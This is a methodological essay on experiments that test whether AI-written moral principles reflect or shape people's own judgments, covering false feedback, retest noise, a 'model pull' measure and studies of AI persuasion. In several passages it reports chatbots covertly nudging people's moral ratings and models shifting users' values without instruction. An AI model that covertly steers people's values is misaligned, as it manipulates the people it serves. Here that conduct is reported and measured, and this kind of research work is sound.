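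Participants' approval is hard to interpret because nobody received a false version. The closest cases were those in which the model had seen only a number, such as a rating of 80 out of 100 for a proposal, and made up the reasons itself. Participants still preferred the AI's version more than half the time, perhaps because they recognised reasons they shared, or because they liked clear writing that took their side. Giving some participants a paragraph written from another person's answers, without telling them, would have shown how much of the 63 percent depended on the paragraph being based on their own answers.

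When participants rated answers written in their name, Yun and colleagues did include false versions, which were based on random values. Over all the questions, these scored 51 on a scale from 0 to 100, against 77 for answers based on participants' own chats. Some participants gave the random answers middling marks because they sounded pleasant or general. The ratings also combined opinion with style, so an answer could score well for sounding like a participant while misstating what they valued.

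Yun and colleagues also showed the 20 participants pairs of unlabelled charts of their values. When one chart came from a questionnaire the person had filled in and the other from the model's answers on their behalf, 15 people chose their own and five chose the model's. Those five may have had reasons other than deference to the model. One realised that she had misread some of the survey questions. Another said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle, and that on a second try she would answer more as the AI had. The researchers also paired each chart with its opposite. A chart made for another participant would have been a harder test, because an opposite is easy to reject, like the absurd rules in the lottery experiments.

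Participants rated a map of topics from their own chats, knowing that the AI had made it for them. On average, they agreed that it represented their values (3.95 out of 5). Nobody rated another person's map under the same description, so it is impossible to tell whether 3.95 is high.

For the feedback loop, the approval that a false principle receives sets a floor. Experimenters should count only the approval above it:

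specific endorsement = share who endorse their own principle − share who endorse a stranger's principle, both labelled "yours"

Suppose 80 percent of people endorse their own principle and 65 percent endorse a stranger's under the same label. The specific endorsement is only 15 points, though a report that 80 percent of users recognised themselves would sound impressive. If half the participants received their own principle and half a stranger's, then 80 / (80 + 65) = 55 percent of those who endorsed a principle were looking at their own, compared with 50 percent of all participants. Ana's endorsement would therefore give almost no evidence about whether the rule came from her judgments.

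Not every endorsement counted in the floor reflects gullibility. Ben's rule fits seven of Ana's ten verdicts, so she could reasonably endorse it as a rough summary of her view. Experimenters should therefore look separately at endorsements of principles that fit badly, because those are the clearest cases of participants relying on the word "your" instead of checking the principle against their verdicts.

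### Deception, consent and debriefing

In the design with 400 people, half of the participants read a false label. A participant might read that she holds a moral view she has never held, and then act on it. Hall and colleagues remark that the reversed opinions might have lasted without a debriefing, and later experiments have found that false feedback can have effects beyond the session.

Participants can't give fully informed consent to a trick that works only if they don't know about it. Hall and colleagues had approval from a university ethics board and written consent, and at the end they showed each person how the paper slip worked. Wu's participants read an explanation before they received the code they needed for payment, and they could withdraw their data, though nobody did. Grassi and colleagues asked for consent again after the debriefing, which seems the fairest of these practices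 because people then know what they are agreeing to. Experimenters can also warn everyone at the start that some information may be inaccurate. The warning may make people more suspicious, but it would do so in every group.

A good debriefing would show Ben which principle he had read, whose judgments it summarised, and which principle the model had inferred from his own judgments. It would also list every verdict he had changed and let him restore the original. If he restores the verdicts he changed to fit Ana's rule, that suggests he changed them because he thought the rule was his. He might also restore them because the experimenters seem to expect it, so people who read true labels should have the same chance to undo their changes, for comparison.

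False labels are a problem when experimenters want to test people again weeks later. If they debrief participants on the first day, participants will know that the label was false when they take the later test. If they wait, participants spend those weeks with a false belief about their own morals. The simplest solution is to use false labels only in studies that finish in one session, and true or neutral labels in studies with a delayed test.

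Some experimenters avoid deception. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told everyone that the study involved no deception. Neither AI nor human advice changed how much participants gave. If either had, the researchers could not have separated the effect of the stated source from the effect of the words, because the AI and the human advisers wrote different things.

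Experimenters can fill all four groups in the origin-by-label design without lying if they state probabilities. For example, they could tell 200 people that there is an 80 percent chance that the principle summarises their own judgments, and tell another 200 that the chance is 20 percent. A computer then draws each person's principle with those odds, so both statements are true. About 160 people in the first group will read their own principle and about 40 will read a stranger's. In the second group, the numbers will be reversed.

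The honest version needs more participants. Comparing a group of 160 with a group of 40 is less precise than comparing two groups of 100, so experimenters would need about 1.6 times as many people to measure the effect of personal fit equally well. The labels are also weaker because the probabilities they state differ by 60 percentage points instead of 100. If people respond in proportion to the stated odds, measuring the effect of the word "your" would take more than four times as many participants.

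## Testing again after a delay

Suppose Ana changes her verdicts on the dinner guest and the surgeon while the harm rule is on her screen. Two weeks later, the experimenters ask her about the same ten lies without showing her the rule. If she still condemns the guest and excuses the surgeon, her revision has lasted without the text that prompted it. If they then ask her once more, they can check whether she changes her verdicts less often than she did before the loop. To interpret either result, they need to know how much moral judgments vary when nobody is trying to change them.

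### Ordinary movement from week to week

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had people judge the same life-and-death dilemmas twice, about a week apart, and invited them back a week later for a third round. In each round, participants rated six dilemmas on a seven-point scale. The researchers changed the characters' names after the first round to make the stories harder to recognise. The correlation between people's ratings in the first two rounds, known as test-retest reliability, was 0.66. Between those rounds, 49 percent of the ratings changed, and those that did moved by 1.93 points on average.

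Changes of mind made for good reasons should last, so the third round tested whether they did. But people who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change it again. Only 16 percent of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and these people accounted for about a sixth of the changes. Most of the changes therefore look like noise. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a second change can continue the first, as when someone goes from 6 to 4 and then to 3.

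How often people change their answers depends heavily on the case. In the larger of the two studies in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues analysed the answers of 52 people who chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients swapped left to right and their features reordered. People made their usual choice at least 99 percent of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 percent of the time on three controversial pairs. Only five people never changed their answer on any pair. People changed their answers most often when the two patients were nearly tied by their own standards, which the researchers estimated from their choices.

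### How far one rating has to move

The reliability determines how much a rating is likely to change by chance. In this formula, SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings or changes are spread around their average:

SD of changes = SD of ratings × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

If nobody's view has really changed and the ratings have a reliability of 0.66, the changes between two tests will have a standard deviation of √0.68, or about 0.82, times that of the ratings. About 95 percent of changes will then be smaller than 1.96 × 0.82 = 1.6 standard deviations of the ratings, so one person's rating has to move further than that to stand out from noise.

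In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's data, 49 percent of ratings changed, by an average of 1.93 points with a standard deviation of 1.28. If rises and falls roughly cancelled out, the standard deviation of all the changes, including the zeros, was √(0.49 × (1.93² + 1.28²)), or about 1.6 points. A rating would have to move more than twice that, or 3.2 points, before experimenters could distinguish the change from wavering. Since people give whole numbers, Ana would have to move at least four points, for example from 2 to 6. The true threshold is probably a little lower, because any real changes of mind in the study also reduced the correlation.

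Asking about more cases helps because random changes partly cancel out, provided experimenters score movement towards the principle as positive and movement away from it as negative.

| Cases averaged for one person | SD of the average change, in SDs of the ratings | Movement needed to stand out, in SDs | Movement needed, in points on the seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
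| 4 | 0.41 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The table assumes that wavering on one case is unrelated to wavering on another. If Ana is in a bad mood and judges every liar more harshly that day, averaging across cases helps less.

Comparing groups also reduces noise. Suppose 100 people read their own principle, 100 read a mismatched one, and everybody rates one case before and after reading. The standard error of the difference between the two average changes is 0.82 × √(2/100), or 0.12 standard deviations. A difference of 0.23 standard deviations, which is less than half a point on the scale, would be distinguishable from noise. The experimenters could then conclude that the personal principles had moved people by half a point on average, but not whether Ana's principle had moved her.

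### Changed answers and changed rules

Two people can change the same number of answers for different reasons. One might favour patients with children throughout but make mistakes in close cases. The other might have switched from favouring patients with children to favouring those who would live longest.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tried to separate changes in people's moral views from noise. They analysed 404 people, who each chose between pairs of kidney patients in three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. For each session, the researchers also fitted a statistical model of how the person weighed eight features of the patients, such as years on the waiting list. They measured how often a person's models from two sessions picked the same patient in 10,000 random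 pairs, and corrected the result for chance agreement.

The researchers split the 404 participants at the median on both measures. Of these, 147 were relatively steady in both their answers and their fitted model, and 153 were unsteady in both. Another 55 gave unsteady answers although their fitted model stayed much the same, as noise would produce. The remaining 49 gave steady answers to the repeated pairs while their fitted model changed.

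People with steady answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have been tired, or may have worked out what mattered to them, and say that choices alone can't show which. So someone who comes to judge every lie by the harm it causes may have simplified her view just by judging many lies.

A fitted model is also an imperfect measure of a person's rule, because 60 choices per session only roughly determine it. Boerstler and colleagues measured this imprecision by simulating participants who applied a fixed rule without error. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant agreed on 88.6 percent of possible pairs. The figure was 79.6 percent for sessions of the same real person and 73.4 percent for models of two different people. Fitting could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement between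 a real person's sessions. Slips may explain part of the remaining 9 points, since the simulated participants made none.

If a model of a person's judgments predicts them less well over time, that is a more direct sign that her rule is changing. If she only makes random slips, a model fitted to her first session should predict her second and fifth sessions equally well. Among the 153 people who were unsteady on both measures, the error rate of such models rose significantly with time for three of the four starting sessions. That suggests their rules drifted, though growing carelessness would have the same effect. In the feedback loop, experimenters can apply the same test to the principle Ana accepts. She is probably making slips if it mispredicts her verdicts equally often in every later session, but she may be moving away from the principle if the mispredictions become more common.

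### Judgments that become steadier

The loop could also help Ana by making her waver less. If her slip rate fell from 10 to 5 percent, the share of her verdicts that change when someone asks again would fall from 18 to 9.5 percent. On ten lies, she would change about two verdicts before the loop and one after it, a difference too small to interpret. But 100 people like her would make about 180 changes in 1,000 pairs of answers before the loop and 95 after it, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

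Judgments also seem to become steadier without any help. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, the correlation rose from 0.66 between the first two rounds to 0.74 between the last two, and the share of ratings that changed fell from 49 to 43 percent. Practice may have caused this, or less steady people may have dropped out, since 288 people contributed to the first comparison and only 241 to the second. Experimenters can therefore credit the loop only with improvement beyond what a comparison group shows on the same schedule.

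Experimenters should use controversial cases, because people's verdicts on easy ones are already almost as steady as they can be. They should also report steadiness together with faithfulness, because Ana could become perfectly steady by adopting the rule "every lie is wrong".

### Lasting changes and whose they are

A change may last without being the person's own. The argument for treating a lasting change as the person's own is that a verdict Ana gave out of politeness should revert once the screen is gone, whereas a principle she recognised as hers should stay with her. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a version of this argument in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, concluding from a two-week retest that participants had internalised a model's arguments and had not merely gone along with them.

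Their first experiment had 124 participants. Everyone judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them a week later with one of two versions of GPT-4o, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. One version reasoned from moral rules and the other from outcomes. Right after the discussions, people who had talked to the rule-based version leaned more towards rules than the other group (a standardised difference of 0.90), and people who had talked to the outcome-based version leaned more towards outcomes (0.98). Two weeks later, the differences had fallen to 0.53 and 0.73.

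The retest makes it unlikely that people were only being agreeable during the conversation. The experiment randomly assigned each person to a version of the model, so the two groups should have held much the same views beforehand. The lasting difference between the groups therefore came from the models, even if some individuals did discover something about themselves.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Teng and colleagues, reports a second test, in which a chatbot covertly nudged people's moral ratings. The scale ran from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), and the chatbot was instructed to lower any rating above 5 and raise any rating below 5. Each participant discussed four situations with it, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, for five minutes each. As a control, participants also rated four other situations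 and then chatted about neutral topics. Ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately and were 6.81 two weeks later, when 47 people answered again. Of these people, 26 had also given ratings below 5, and those ratings rose from 3.19 to 4.44 immediately and were 4.67 two weeks later.

The standardised shift was larger after two weeks, but the ratings did not differ significantly from those given right after the conversations. The chatbot also always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway because of regression to the mean. Control ratings that had started above 5 also fell over the two weeks, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about level, so the chatbot's effect on these ratings shrank relative to similar control cases. The evidence for the immediate effect is stronger, because the control ratings had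 not moved by the end of the five-minute chats.

Even a partly lasting effect counts against the inference. The chatbot pushed each person in a direction that depended on their starting rating, so it could make one participant stricter about the manager and another more lenient. It was instructed to raise relevant considerations, such as irreversible harm or the pressure on the wrongdoer, so some people may have changed their minds for reasons they had weighed, but it chose considerations that favoured one side.

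Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, produced lasting changes in people's attitudes without giving them any arguments. In their first experiment, 140 people rated 12 political statements on a tablet from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). The tablet then reversed two of each person's answers, much as the paper slip did in the experiment by Hall and colleagues. People accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. Participants rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later and once more after about a week.

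| Share of answers on the opposite side of the scale from the original | A few minutes later | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: altered and accepted | 73% | 41% |
| First experiment: not altered | 11% | 12% |
| Second experiment (232 people): altered and accepted | 67% | 47% |
| Second experiment: not altered | 13% | 17% |

These figures overstate the effect somewhat, because people mostly accepted false answers on issues they had felt less sure about. Comparing all the altered answers, including those people corrected, with the unaltered ones avoids this problem. By that measure, the false feedback moved answers by about 13 points within minutes and 5 points a week later in the first experiment, and by about 12 and 7 points in the second.

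Half of the participants also had to explain their supposed opinions. Among the false answers that people accepted, explaining them added about 10 points to the shift. This may be the most worrying result for the feedback loop, because asking Ana to justify a principle she has just accepted might make her hold it more firmly, whoever wrote it. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who had to explain themselves corrected more of the false answers, and those they still accepted may have been about issues they cared less about. Across all the altered answers, explaining made no significant difference.

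Some lasting changes seem beneficial. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), people who had a reflective conversation with an AI became more aware that their beliefs might be wrong than a comparison group did. The difference was just as large 14 days later. But reflective dialogue, covert persuasion and false feedback can all have effects that last a week or more, so persistence can't show which one occurred.

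Fading is more informative, because if Ana goes back to her old verdicts, she has not settled on the new view. Many effects of conversations with AI fade. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the shift in value priorities had faded by the next task. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats felt warmer towards Republicans after a five-minute chat with a bot about how Republicans think, but most of the effect was gone within a week. The longest follow-up is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), where the AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points after 5 to 10 months. That average could mean that everyone kept about a seventh of the change, or that one person in seven kept all of it.

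A change of view that fades by the retest may still have come from reflection, because people also forget good arguments. Experimenters learn more by comparing groups again at the retest. If revisions that people made to fit a stranger's principle last as well as those they made to fit their own, personal fit doesn't explain why the revisions last.

### When to ask and what to ask

The following schedule separates lasting change from wavering in four sessions.

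| Day | What participants do | What the experimenters learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge the cases, from which the model induces a principle | the starting view |
| 8 | Judge the cases again, go through the loop or a comparison activity, then judge half of the cases once more | ordinary wavering, and the immediate change |
| 22 | Judge all the cases and some new ones, with no reminder of the principle | what has survived |
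| 29 | Judge all of them again | whether judgments are steadier than before |

The two baselines, on days 1 and 8, are as far apart as the two follow-ups, so experimenters can compare how much people waver before and after the loop. The second baseline is also a fairer starting point for measuring change, because the model has not fitted its principle to the slips people make on day 8.

Extra sessions also reduce noise. With one rating before the loop and one after it, a person's rating has to move 1.6 standard deviations to stand out from the noise. Averaging two baselines lowers that threshold to 1.4, and averaging two follow-ups as well lowers it to 1.1. These figures assume that the noise on different days is unrelated. A further test after six months would be useful, since an effect that lasts two weeks may still fade later.

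On day 8, participants judge only half of the cases after the loop, because stating a new verdict may itself commit them to it. A computer should choose the half at random for each person. If revisions last better on the cases they judged that day, part of the persistence comes from having stated the verdict.

The follow-up invitation should describe a study of everyday situations without mentioning the AI or the principle. If Ana reads "your principle about lying" in the email, the experimenters will be testing whether she still accepts it when reminded. They can test that separately by showing her the principle again at the end of the last session. If her verdicts have drifted back and she now rejects the principle, she probably never accepted it firmly. If they have drifted back but she accepts it again, she may have forgotten it or be deferring to it a second time.

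The old cases show whether a revision lasted, and the new ones show whether Ana can apply the principle without help. She might condemn the dinner guest again because she remembers doing so on day 8. But if she then excuses a nephew who tells his aunt that he loves an ugly scarf, she has remembered the verdict without applying the principle behind it. Experimenters should write the new cases in advance and check in a pilot study that they are about as difficult as the old ones. They should also change the names and order of the old cases and mix them with the new ones.

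Changing the names doesn't stop people from remembering their answers, and their memories can be wrong. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people who had accepted false versions of their earlier answers later remembered 68 percent of those answers as closer to the false version than they really were. They misremembered 19 percent of the answers that nobody had altered. Ana might therefore repeat a revised verdict because she believes she has always held it. After the last judgments, experimenters can ask her what she answered on day 1 and compare her reply with the record. If she can say that she changed her mind and explain why in her own words, she has at least noticed the change.

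People also drop out of studies with repeated sessions. Of the 1,410 people in the study by Keswani and colleagues, 132 completed all five sessions and passed the attention checks. Lyu and colleagues lost 21 percent of their participants over three sessions. Teng and colleagues lost only six of 53. They found no significant differences between those six and the others in starting ratings, age or gender, but six people are too few for such a comparison to detect much. Equal dropout rates in every group are reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have left each group.

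Suppose 100 people go through the loop, and two weeks later 60 still follow the principle and 40 do not. If half of those 40 never return, the experimenters will find that 60 of the remaining 80, or 75 percent, still follow it. Assuming that everyone who left went back to their old verdicts gives a cautious estimate of 60 percent. When experimenters compare groups, they should also calculate the least favourable case, in which the missing people in the loop group kept no revisions and the missing people in the comparison group kept all of theirs. Paying a bonus for finishing every session, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did, may reduce dropout and so keep these estimates close together.

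## Detecting the model's own views in people's revisions

If Ana still follows the harm rule a month after the loop, the rule may have been hers all along, or she may have adopted the extracting model's preference. To look for the model's preferences directly, experimenters can ask it to judge the same cases and see whether Ana's revisions move towards its verdicts. They can also give people with similar judgments different extracting models and compare the views they end up with. Before recruiting anyone, they can give the model meaningless verdicts and see what principles it still writes.

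### Model pull

Model pull is how far a person's answer moves toward the model's own answer, as a share of the initial distance between the two. To measure it, experimenters ask the extracting model to rate every case on the participants' scale. They should do this in a fresh conversation, because a model that has read Ana's ratings may echo them. They should also ask several times and average the results, because a model's ratings vary between attempts. For *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) averaged ten separate answers to each question from most of the models tested.

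Suppose Ana rates four of the lies from 1 (not wrong at all) to 7 (extremely wrong), goes through the loop and rates them again.

| Lie | Ana's first rating | Model's rating | Gap (model − first) | Ana's second rating | Revision (second − first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dinner guest praises a bad meal | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| The surgeon hides the risk of an operation | 6 | 3 | −3 | 5 | −1 |
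| The woman says she can't find her drunk friend's keys | 3 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| The student blames a broken computer | 5 | 6 | 1 | 4 | −1 |

In the dinner guest case, Ana's rating moved 2 of the 4 points between her first rating and the model's, a pull of 0.5. Researchers who study advice call this ratio the weight of advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that a final answer close to the model's doesn't show influence by itself, because the person may have started close to it.

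Averaging the four ratios (0.5, 0.33, 0 and −1) gives −0.04, as if Ana had ignored the model. But a one-point wobble on the student's lie counts as much as her two-point move on the dinner guest, because the gap on the student's lie is so small. A regression avoids this by fitting one pull to all the ratings:

revision = pull × gap + error

The best-fitting value is:

pull = sum of (gap × revision) / sum of (gap²)

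For Ana, this is (8 + 3 + 0 − 1) / (16 + 9 + 4 + 1) = 10/30, or 0.33.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses this regression to measure how far people follow advice. As a check, it also averages the ratios after dropping cases with small gaps and setting ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. Noise alone would make this average positive, because random movement away from the adviser counts as zero while random movement towards the adviser still counts.

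Experimenters can learn little about one person from four ratings, so they would pool many participants. They could then use a mixed-effects regression, which estimates the average pull towards the model while allowing for differences between people. In *Mixed-effects regression*, Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024) recommend this method for research on advice. The variation between participants matters because an average near zero could mean that nobody moved, or that half the participants moved towards the model and half moved away.

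Some of Ana's revisions towards the model's ratings also bring her closer to the principle, which the loop invites her to consider. If raters score each case as the harm rule would judge it, experimenters can estimate the influence of the principle and of the model's own ratings in one regression, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* does for people with two advisers. Any remaining shift towards the model would suggest that its wording or explanations also conveyed its view. Experimenters should report the total shift towards the model too, without adjusting for the principle, because the model may have put its view into the principle.

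Model pull also can't measure whether the model made Ana more certain of a view they already shared, because the gap in the regression is then zero.

### The pull that noise creates

People who never see anything from the model will also seem to move towards it. Suppose Ana's settled rating of some other lie is 3, but she is equally likely to say 2 or 4 each time she is asked. The model rates the lie 6. If she first says 2, the gap is 4 and her second answer is on average one point higher. If she first says 4, the gap is 2 and her second answer is on average one point lower. The regression gives (4 × 1 − 2 × 1) / (16 + 4) = 0.10, so Ana appears to have moved a tenth of the way towards the model's rating, even though she never saw it.

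This is regression to the mean, which looks like pull because her first answer appears in both the gap and the revision. If the noise in her two answers is unrelated, the size of the error is:

pull from noise = variance of the noise in one answer / average squared gap

In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's data, the changes between two ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points (a variance of 2.6). If all of that was noise, each rating contributed half the variance, about 1.3. The average squared gap in Ana's four cases is 30/4 = 7.5, so noise alone would produce a pull of about 1.3/7.5, or 0.17. If the model's ratings were typically two points from people's own, the average squared gap would be about 4, and noise would produce a pull of 1.3/4, or 0.33, the same as Ana showed after going through the loop.

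Medical researchers know this problem well. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, many trials of blood pressure drugs reported that the drugs worked best in patients with very high pressure, but the pattern disappeared under apparently appropriate analysis. *Many continuous variables should be analyzed using the relative scale*, a study of drugs that prevent breathing trouble during exercise, estimated the error from 45 people who took the exercise test twice on a placebo. Their slope relating change to starting value was −0.153, compared with −0.691 in the main analysis of the drugs.

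Experimenters can do the same with a group that answers twice and never sees the model's text. The model still rates the cases, so they can calculate a pull for this group and subtract it. Suppose the pull is 0.42 in the loop group and 0.17 in the comparison group. The difference, 0.25, is a little too low if Ana travels part of the distance between her settled view and the model's, because her slips are part of the measured gap. Dividing by 1 − 0.17 corrects for this:

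model pull = (pull in the loop group − pull in the comparison group) / (1 − pull in the comparison group) = 0.25 / 0.83 = 0.30

Subtracting the result for a group that reflects unaided also removes the movement that reflection causes on its own. If thinking carefully leads most people towards the view the model happens to hold, they will move towards it without any AI. Measuring pull against people who only answered again would mean counting that movement as influence.

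### Different models for the same judgments

Experimenters can also assign people at random to models with different outlooks that extract principles from their verdicts. In the strictest version, both models write a principle from Ana's verdicts and a computer picks at random which one she sees, as with the harm rule and the agreement rule. Any systematic difference between the groups then comes from the choice of model, and noise affects both groups equally.

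Economists used similar reasoning to ask whether markets reveal or change what people want. People usually demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it, but this gap tends to shrink when they trade repeatedly. In *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) describe two explanations. Traders might be learning to act on preferences they already had, or their preferences might be shifting towards the prices they saw, an effect they called shaping.

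*The willingness-to-accept/willingness-to-pay disparity in repeated markets* (Isoni, 2011) describes an experiment in which people traded lotteries in auctions where the middle valuation set the price. Some held a high-value lottery and others a low-value one, and the price was higher in auctions where most people held the high-value lottery. Over repeated rounds, people's valuations moved towards the prices in their own auction. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (2007) suggests that people use prices as cues when their preferences are vague. Ana, who had never stated a principle about lying, may use a model's sentence as a cue in the same way.

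When people's valuations move towards a market price, the price hasn't always shaped their preferences. Suppose a trader values a lottery at £4, asks for £6 and misses a good deal when the price is £5. If she asks for less next time, she moves towards both the price and her own valuation. In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) therefore arranged auctions in which some of their 204 participants had no such mistakes to correct, because the prices they faced were always very good or always very bad for them. These participants' valuations still moved towards the price. Later rounds in which mistakes did cost money sometimes weakened the effect but did not remove it.

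The feedback loop allows a similar test. Ana rated the student's lie 5, which already fits the harm rule, so she has no conflict to resolve. If the model rates that lie 7 and Ana moves to 6 after reading its text, a wish for coherence doesn't explain the change.

The clearest demonstration of shaping is an experiment in Tufano (2008), *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, which assigned 200 students at random to 32 small markets. The students stated how much they would want to be paid to drink 60 millilitres of vinegar mixed with Lucozade, a soft drink, and the middle answer became the price. How much a stranger dislikes the drink should not affect anyone's own answer. In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17 percent of the variation in people's answers, about what chance produces with so many small groups (31/199, or 16 percent). By the sixth round,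 they accounted for 57 percent.

Tufano also fitted the formula for pull, using the last price instead of the model's rating, and got 0.77. Noise probably accounts for some of that estimate, since every participant saw prices. The growing differences between markets are better evidence of influence, because noise alone would not make randomly formed groups drift apart. However, *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* found little support for bids moving towards observed prices, although Isoni reads the same experiments as showing such a tendency.

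### Models with opposite moral principles

Lyu and colleagues, whose two-week retest showed lasting effects, ran the same kind of comparison with rule-based and outcome-based versions of GPT-4o. In ten of their 20 dilemmas, a harmful act led to the better outcome, so following rules and weighing outcomes favored different choices. In the other ten, the harmful act did too little good to be justified on either view. Comparing a person's answers across the two sets gives separate scores for following rules and for weighing outcomes.

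| Group in the first experiment | Rule score before | Rule score after | Outcome score before | Outcome score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to the rule-based version | −0.23 | 0.60 | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Talked to the outcome-based version | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.24 | 0.60 |

The groups started with nearly equal scores, and each version of the model raised the score that matched its instructions without significantly changing the other. The conversations were short, averaging about two and a half exchanges per dilemma.

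The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group that judged the dilemmas without AI. The average outcome score was 0.62 after talking to the outcome-based version, −0.59 after the rule-based version and 0.01 without AI, so the two versions moved people about equally far in opposite directions. The average rule score was 0.45 after the rule-based version, −0.28 after the outcome-based version and −0.18 without AI, so the rule-based version caused nearly all of the difference between the two. In standardised terms, the rule-based version raised rule scores by 0.77 and lowered outcome scores by 0.75, and the outcome-based version raised outcome scores by 0.67. Without the group that had no AI, Lyu and colleagues would have known that the two versions had different effects, but not which one had moved people.

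Participants then rated 11 policies they had not discussed with the models, including the death penalty, mandatory vaccination and freedom to have an abortion. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based version reduced people's willingness to vote for all 11 by raising their rule scores. The outcome-based version had no such effect. This estimate is weaker evidence than the scores, because the researchers randomised which model people talked to but not how strongly they believed in rules. People with higher rule scores may differ in other ways that affect their views on policy.

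The researchers instructed these models to reason from a chosen principle and had them discuss the same dilemmas used for scoring. An extracting model that only summarises verdicts would probably have a smaller effect. Experimenters can still test their methods with a deliberately slanted model. If they instruct one extracting model to favour outcome-based principles and their measures don't detect the difference, a null result for an ordinary model is very little evidence that it has no influence.

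### Three models told only to help people think

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai tested models that had no principle to promote. They gave 200 adults in the United States three real dilemmas from an online advice forum, one after another. In one, someone must decide whether to accept a better job in another city or stay where their partner wants to live. After writing advice for each dilemma, participants rated how much short descriptions of people resembled them. The researchers used these ratings to calculate each participant's value priorities. Personal focus means giving more weight to independence, achievement and power, and social focus to tradition, security and caring for others.

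The study used AI only for the second dilemma. In three groups of 50, each person discussed it for up to ten minutes with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. All three models had the same instructions to act as a "thinking partner" without recommending an action or advocating any values. A fourth group read a fixed text of about 350 words, which the researchers assembled from the three models' output. The text only restated considerations already in the dilemma.

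| Model | Shift towards personal focus compared with the fixed-text group, in scale points | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

Most of the shift came from higher ratings for achievement and power. People's ratings of caring for others changed little.

The models shifted people's values without being instructed to, and higher ratings of the AI's quality or trustworthiness did not predict a larger shift. Experimenters who run the feedback loop therefore can't rule out influence by telling the model to summarise impartially or by asking participants whether it seemed fair.

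On the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the other groups' personal focus differed from the fixed-text group's by −0.06 to 0.08 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. About a third of the narrowing since the second dilemma came from a 0.11-point rise in the fixed-text group's score, and the rest came from drops of 0.20 to 0.27 points in the other groups' scores.

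The researchers also looked for traces of the conversations in people's advice. Any two texts about the same dilemma will share some words, so they compared each person's advice with the AI's messages from her own conversation and from a yoked one, which another participant had held with the same model about the same dilemma. The share of her words that also appeared in the AI's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for her own conversation, and her advice was also closer to it in meaning. The longest sequence of shared words averaged fewer than two, so people were not copying whole sentences.

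Rahman and colleagues interpret this as people taking up what their AI wrote, but participants may also have influenced the AI. If a participant tells the AI that the partner's happiness matters most, the AI will probably discuss it, and she may then repeat her own idea in her advice. Every conversation opened with the same scripted message, so the AI's first reply could not reflect anything the participant had typed. Comparing her advice with only the first reply she received and the yoked first reply would show whether she had taken words from the AI.

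The advice did not become more alike across participants. The dilemma accounted for 81 percent of the variation in a simplified map of the texts' meanings, and the participant's group accounted for 0.6 percent. An experimenter who checked only for similar writing among people who used the same model would have missed the shift in their values.

The study has no group without AI text, so it estimates only what a conversation adds to reading a short AI summary, which may itself have changed readers' views. People also spent longer on the task when they had a conversation (12 to 14 minutes) than when they read the summary (9 minutes). Each dilemma set the writer's own interests against those of other people, and anyone who spends longer on such a problem might come to sympathise with the writer. A group that thought alone for the same time, or talked to another person, would have tested that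 explanation.

### Models that lean the same way

Without the fixed-text group, Rahman and colleagues would have seen three groups move in nearly the same direction. The largest difference between models was 0.145 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They might have concluded that the choice of model hardly matters, and inferred from this that the models had no influence.

Randomly assigning people to different models can miss a leaning that the models share. If one extracting model raises people's ratings of harmful acts by 0.4 points and another raises them by 0.3, comparing the two groups shows a difference of only 0.1. Comparing each group with one that never sees AI text would show the full shifts.

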